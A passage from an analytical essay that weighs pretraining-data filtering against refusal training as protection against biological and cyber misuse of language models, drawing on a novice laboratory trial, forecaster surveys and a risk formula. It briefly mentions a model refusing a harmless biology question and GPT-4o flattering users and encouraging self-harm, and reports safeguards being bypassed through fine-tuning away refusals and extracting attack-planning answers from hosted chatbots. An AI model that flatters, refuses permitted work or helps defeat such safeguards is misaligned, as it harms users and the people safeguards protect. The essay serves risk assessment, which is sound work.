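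Hosted models are also easier to correct. After an update to GPT-4o in April 2025, outside testers found that the model flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to an earlier version. Casper and colleagues point out that the company couldn't do the same with the open-weight gpt-oss. If researchers discover a new kind of hazard, a provider can add it to the refusal training and classifiers, but a developer who relies on filtering has to pretrain again.

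Refusal can also cover skills that filtering can't isolate. A company can let its model help a verified customer look for flaws in the customer's own software and refuse the same help to a stranger, whereas filtering would remove the skill for both.

The argument from safeguards is least convincing when an attacker needs only a few answers or can act faster than the company can respond. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge both limits. The argument also depends on keeping the weights secure, which a company can't guarantee. Filtering would help a hosted service most if its weights were stolen, because restoring missing knowledge is harder than removing a refusal.

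## How far estimates of catastrophe should move

Even if a developer could prove that a model lacks hazardous knowledge, the chance of a misuse catastrophe would fall only if attackers needed to get that knowledge from the model. The best evidence on whether they do comes from an experiment in which people with almost no laboratory experience tried to do part of the work of making a virus.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

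*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that the nonprofit Active Site ran in the summer of 2025. The researchers randomly split 153 people, mostly undergraduates, into two groups. The first, of 76 people, could use the internet but no AI tools. The other 77 could also use the newest models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off.

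The participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory. Everyone got safety training and four hours of practice with language models, but no instruction in laboratory technique. They also had to choose which materials to request from a list that included irrelevant ones.

The main measure was whether someone completed three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a harmless virus of a kind used in gene therapy. Four of the 77 people with models completed all three (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with anything from models cutting the completion rate by about three quarters to models multiplying it by 2.6.

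So few people succeeded that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. At the rate they observed without models, a trial of this size had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

People with models did slightly better on other measures. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of them succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without models. A larger share of the group with models also reached 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. In an analysis of all five tasks in the trial, Hong and colleagues estimate that models multiply the chance of success on a typical task by 1.42, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. This suggests modest help, but they designed the analysis after seeing how few people had finished, and the interval includes no effect.

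The trial's result weakens the case for alarm about AI and biological weapons, and also the case for removing hazardous knowledge from models. If models add little to what a novice can do with the internet, removing that knowledge prevents little harm. Anyone who uses the trial to show that open models are harmless therefore can't consistently claim that filtering makes them much safer.

It is less clear how far the result extends to other people and newer models. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, points out that the trial directly tested only one route to harm, a novice doing laboratory work. One of METR's researchers helped lead the trial. The trial may also understate what models can do, because many participants were probably slow to learn how to use them. For example, 40% of those with models never uploaded a picture, though doing so might have helped when an experiment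 failed.

The effect seems much larger for work on a computer. According to the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet on eight sets of computer-based biology tasks. The review adds that people with basic university training may gain more than novices, because they ask more precise questions and can judge the answers. For laboratory work, it still relies on the trial of mid-2025 models, and no comparable trial with 2026 models seems to have appeared.

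### Unskilled hands or bad advice

One explanation for the weak result is tacit knowledge, know-how that people gain through practice and find hard to put into words. Participants in both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model, which makes sense if they mainly needed to see how someone handles cells. In that case, removing facts from a model would hardly affect a novice's chances.

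Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, give another explanation, based on the participants' chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks. They looked at the task in which participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a bank of 17 and then assemble them. By the trial's own count, 56 people with models had requested the right pieces, but only 12 succeeded in the laboratory. That looks like a lack of manual skill. But many of the 56 had also requested wrong pieces, and some then used those. Only 29 people made their last attempt with a combination and a method that could have worked:

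12 ÷ 56 ≈ 21%

12 ÷ 29 ≈ 41%

The bench work may therefore have been about half as hard as it seemed. The 41% is probably too high for novices in general, since people who chose the right pieces may also have been more careful in the lab. Rodriguez and colleagues found that the models had often given bad advice and 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes. A new trial could therefore find more uplift.

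This makes AI look more dangerous, but it helps the case for filtering less than one might expect. To choose the right pieces, a model had to apply ordinary molecular biology to sequences the participants already had. A filter aimed at papers on dangerous viruses would probably leave that skill intact. A filtered 2026 model might therefore give good advice where the unfiltered models of 2025 gave bad advice.

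Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, argue that inexperience is a weak barrier to misuse. They estimate that a beginner can learn manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, but needs years to learn to diagnose unfamiliar failures. They think the simplest routes to misuse require only the basic skills.

The trial partly supports this. More than half of the novices without models learned to keep human cells alive through three rounds of growth. But over nine in ten participants in each group failed to complete the three core tasks, even though they were given a laboratory and materials. An attacker would also have to obtain both without attracting attention, which the trial did not test.

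### What forecasters expect

In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 study *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalists with good forecasting records estimated the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people. The median expert estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if language models reached several levels of ability, such as matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test.

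The institute also asked how mitigation would change the risk. But a forecast about safeguards in general doesn't directly apply to filtering, whose effect depends on how much of the risk comes from knowledge stored in the model and how easily attackers can recover it.

The institute ran a second survey alongside the laboratory trial. Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that the median forecasts among 77 participants were that 12% of novices would complete the core tasks without models and 27% would with them. The virologists in the group were the least accurate, with median forecasts of 30% and 40%.

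Learning the real results changed respondents' views of the danger only slightly. Of the 65 people who answered a second survey, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028, 30 kept it and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. One reason may be that the question covered laboratory accidents and attacks by trained people as well as attacks by novices.

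Parry and colleagues also asked the forecasters to suppose that a future trial found a success rate of 25% with models and 5% without. The forecasters' median estimate of the annual outbreak risk was then 0.7%. They therefore expected even a fivefold improvement in novices' laboratory success to go with an increase of only about 0.4 percentage points in that risk. An increase of that size would still mean many expected deaths, but it limits how much filtering could help by keeping novices ignorant.

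These estimates are opinions about rare events, and the same people had greatly overestimated how much models would help in the trial. They may now be underestimating it. They expected only 7% of novices with models to succeed in a repeat of the trial in 2026 and 11% in 2030, and they made those forecasts before Rodriguez and colleagues published their analysis of the bad advice.

### A formula for the remaining risk

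A simple formula shows how the different uncertainties combine:

remaining AI-added risk = D × [1 − v × f × (1 − q)]

- D is the AI-added risk, the extra chance of a catastrophe that exists because attackers can use AI.
- v is how confident we are, from 0 to 1, that the knowledge is really absent from the model.
- f is the share of D that runs through the model's own knowledge. The rest comes from things like reading documents, writing software and saving the attacker labour.
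- q is the chance that an attacker restores the missing knowledge or replaces it, for instance with documents or another model.

Removal can affect only the share f of what a model adds to the chance of success. Attackers get part of that share back, and they keep all of it if the knowledge was never absent from the model. In the antique clock example, an unfiltered model added 40 percentage points to the chance of a successful repair, so f would be 0.25 if filtering removed 10 of those points and 0.875 if it removed 35.

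The table applies the formula to removal and to trained refusal. All the inputs are illustrative, since nobody has measured them.

| Case | v | f | q | Share of D that remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge certainly absent, hard to restore or replace | 1 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 52% |
| The same, with 70% confidence that it is absent | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 66% |
| Knowledge certainly absent, easy to restore or replace | 1 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 94% |
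| Refusal and monitoring in a hosted model | 1 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 46% |
| Refusal in an open-weight model | 1 | 0.9 | 0.98 | 98% |

In these examples, doubt about whether the knowledge is absent subtracts 14 percentage points, while making the knowledge easy to restore or replace subtracts 42. Better verification is therefore of limited use if an attacker can easily restore or replace what was removed.

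For refusal, v means confidence that the safeguard exists, which anyone can check by sending the model a dangerous request. The share f can be high because a company can have its model refuse every kind of help, including reading a paper the user has pasted in. How far the estimate should move then depends almost entirely on q, which here means the chance that an attacker gets past the safeguards.

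Recent tests suggest that 0.4 may be too low for an attacker who needs only a few answers. According to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026), investigators from the US Government Accountability Office got usable information from Claude, Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT in less than 12 hours of testing each. Their scenarios involved explosives and the electrical grid, not biology, and they supplemented the answers with outside sources and their own experience. The office acknowledges that it ran too few trials for statistical significance.

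SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) reports that a model's responses to the same prompts in a test of biology refusals can also vary from day to day, although most models' scores were stable over the first month of regular tracking. However, q could be lower for a long project because the company has more chances to step in.

With open weights, q is close to 1, and an attacker may not have to remove the refusals. Casper and colleagues report that people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards.

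A single value of q averages over large differences between attackers. If novices account for half of D with a q of 0.2, and specialists for the other half with a q of 0.9, the average q is 0.55. With v = 1 and f = 0.6, 73% of the AI-added risk would remain. The result therefore depends partly on who is likely to cause a catastrophe, which tests of a model can't measure.

### When an unfiltered model is a download away

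An attacker can restore the knowledge in a filtered model or switch to another model that never lost it. If r is the chance of restoring it, s is the chance of finding a good substitute, and the two are independent, then:

q = 1 − (1 − r) × (1 − s)

If restoring the knowledge is difficult (r = 0.2) but comparable unfiltered weights are public (s = 0.9), then q is 0.92, and with v = 1 and f = 0.6, about 95% of the AI-added risk remains. Making restoration impossible would reduce that only to 94%. If substitutes became scarce instead (s = 0.1), 57% would remain, with r still at 0.2. For a single open model, the availability of unfiltered substitutes therefore matters far more than the quality of its filter.

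Good substitutes for a filtered model currently arrive fast. The Decoder reports that the UK AI Security Institute put the gap between open and closed models at four to seven months, down from six to ten at the start of 2025. Suppose a company published a filtered model as capable as the best closed one, and attackers would have used it for three years had it not been filtered. If an equally capable unfiltered model followed after four to seven months, the filter would make a difference for only 11% to 19% of that time.

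Most open models are behind the closed ones at release and already have open rivals. On Moonshot's own test of hacking ability, for instance, the open-weight DeepSeek V4.1 Flash outscored the filtered Kimi K3.1 Pro.

*Asking open models about molecular biology* (bede.im, 2026) reports a test in which several models got the same harmless question about preparing clinical samples. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds, but all the open-weight models answered. A molecular biologist scored the best answers from Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro at 85%, compared with 75% for the older Claude Opus 5. The test used one question and one judge, and these models could search for papers, so it reveals little about what they had stored in their weights. It does show that someone who is refused can get a good answer from another model for a dollar or less.

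In cybersecurity, substitutes are less interchangeable but probably still good enough. Infosecurity Magazine's *Three AI Models Agree on Just One of 121 Potential Code Flaws* reports that the security firm Echo had three models look for flaws in the same open-source packages. Nine findings from the open-weight GLM-5.3 passed automated tests, compared with 25 from Claude Mythos 5.1, but GLM's searches cost about $22 in total and Claude's cost $303. Of the 121 potential flaws, 100 appeared in only one model's results. Each model ran only once, so some of the disagreement may be chance.

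If models find such different flaws, filtering one model could hide some flaws that no other model would have found. That matters more to the owner of a particular program than to a criminal who can attack any of thousands of programs and needs only one flaw.

### One model, all open models and total risk

People can agree that a filter works and still disagree about how much it matters, because they are estimating different things. It helps to keep three estimates separate.

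The estimate for one model measures how much that model would help someone who downloads it, so other models are irrelevant and q includes only restoration. With v = 0.7, f = 0.6 and r = 0.2, the model would provide about two-thirds as much harmful help as an unfiltered twin. A good test comparing a filtered model with its twin can directly support such a claim.

An estimate of the risk from all future open releases depends on what other developers do. If ten companies publish comparable models and each has an independent 90% chance of filtering properly, the chance that all ten do so is only about 35%, and attackers can use any model that wasn't properly filtered. A successful filter should therefore change expectations about future releases mainly if it leads other developers or governments to adopt the same standard.

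The unfiltered models that are already public will gradually fall behind newer ones. If every new open model were well filtered, attackers who wanted the missing knowledge would have to use increasingly outdated models, or combine an old model that has the knowledge with a new one that reasons better. Filtering across the industry would then slow the growth of risk more than it would reduce current risk.

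Total catastrophe risk also includes everything that people could do without AI. The forecasts from 2025 allow a rough calculation for biology. If the annual risk is 0.3% without stronger models and 1.5% with them, D is about 1.2 percentage points. This treats the difference between two median forecasts as the AI-added risk, and it includes accidents as well as deliberate attacks. With f = 0.6 throughout, the results are:

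| Scenario | v | q | Share of D that remains | Annual risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No removal | – | – | 100% | 1.50% |
| One filtered model, comparable unfiltered weights public | 1 | 0.92 | 95% | 1.44% |
| All comparable open models filtered, some doubt about absence | 0.7 | 0.2 | 66% | 1.10% |
| All comparable open models filtered, absence certain | 1 | 0.2 | 52% | 0.92% |

The last two rows assume that attackers can't turn to hosted models instead. If they can get around a hosted model's safeguards in an afternoon, that model becomes the substitute, and q is much higher than 0.2. Filtering open models therefore works best if companies also protect their closed models well.

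The effect would be smaller with the later forecasts. If D is only 0.4 percentage points, as in the hypothetical trial with fivefold uplift, a single filtered model lowers the annual risk from 0.70% to about 0.68%. Nobody can estimate epidemic risk precisely enough to detect such a change.

### Biology and cyberattacks

Filtering can do more in biology, where reasoning is a poor substitute for experimental results. The share f could be fairly high for an attacker who doesn't know which papers to look for, but much lower for a trained virologist with an agent that reads them.

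The size of D is more doubtful. According to enikos.gr's summary of a *New York Times* analysis, Drew Endy, a synthetic biologist at Stanford, called the net effect of today's chatbots on biological risk relatively limited. The analysis describes models trained on DNA and other biological data as the greater concern. If that is right, filtering chatbots addresses the smaller part of the problem. Attackers can restore filtered knowledge to the biological models for less than $100, using public sequences.

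In cybersecurity, D may be easier to establish because an AI agent can do most of the work itself. The trial of novices isn't evidence about D here, because cyberattacks don't require laboratory skills such as cell culture. However, successful break-ins would rarely lead to mass harm, and estimates of D should reflect that.

The share f is probably much lower for hacking, since a model can find flaws by reading code and testing its guesses. If f were 0.2 for hacking and 0.6 for biology, with v = 1 and q = 0.2 for both, filtering every comparable open model would leave 84% of the AI-added risk from cyberattacks and 52% of the risk from biology.

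Delay helps more in cybersecurity than in biology. If filtering kept an ability out of open models for four to seven months, companies could use closed models to find and repair many flaws before attackers got equally good tools. The delay helps only if defenders use it, and many organisations are slow to update their software. In biology, defences such as vaccines and better screening of DNA orders take longer to arrive than software fixes.

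### A large reduction or almost none

The case for a large reduction is strongest for biology, and it depends on models improving. There are far more novices than virologists, and a novice needs a model that can choose a workable plan and recognise what went wrong. If 2026 models no longer make the mistakes that ruined many attempts in 2025, and people can learn basic laboratory skills in weeks, lack of expert knowledge may become the main remaining obstacle. A good filter would keep that obstacle in place, and most people who could restore the knowledge to a model have enough expertise to need it less.

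Timing strengthens this case, because a developer who waits for proof that models help attackers can't go back and filter a published model. Attackers will be able to run open weights released in 2026 with the tools of 2030. METR proposes laboratory trials about every six months, so that companies can strengthen safeguards if the results are bad, but it makes an exception for irreversible releases. Filtering could therefore be worth its modest cost even if D is probably small today. If all leading open developers filtered and careful tests confirmed the results, v = 0.95, f = 0.9 and q = 0.15 might be reasonable. With those values, 27% of the AI-added risk would remain.

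Someone can accept that filtering works and still expect almost no reduction in risk because of the other terms in the formula. The only large laboratory trial found no clear uplift, so D may be small. The attackers most capable of causing mass harm are governments and trained specialists, who need a model to do work for them more than they need it to supply facts, so f may be small too. And q is close to 1 as long as anyone can download a comparable unfiltered model or a restored copy of the filtered one. With v = 0.7, f = 0.3 and q = 0.9, about 98% of the AI-added risk remains.

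The second case is more convincing for a single open model released in 2026. Comparable unfiltered models are easy to find, so substitution alone cancels most of the benefit, even with generous values for v and f. The first case could become realistic in biology if most developers adopted filtering and the remaining unfiltered models fell far behind. It seems unlikely for hacking even then, because f is probably too low.

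A new laboratory trial could narrow the disagreement about D and f by adding a third group. One group would have only the internet, one would also have an unfiltered model, and one would have its filtered twin. Then, for that kind of user and task:

f ≈ (success with unfiltered model − success with filtered model) ÷ (success with unfiltered model − success with internet only)

The 2025 trial cost $1.9 million, according to METR, which considers finding skilled staff a bigger obstacle than money. A trial with three groups would need many more participants, or easier tasks, because success rates of 5% to 7% leave too few successes to compare. It would also need a filtered model good enough that people would want its help, and an otherwise identical unfiltered model. Only a developer willing to train both could supply them.
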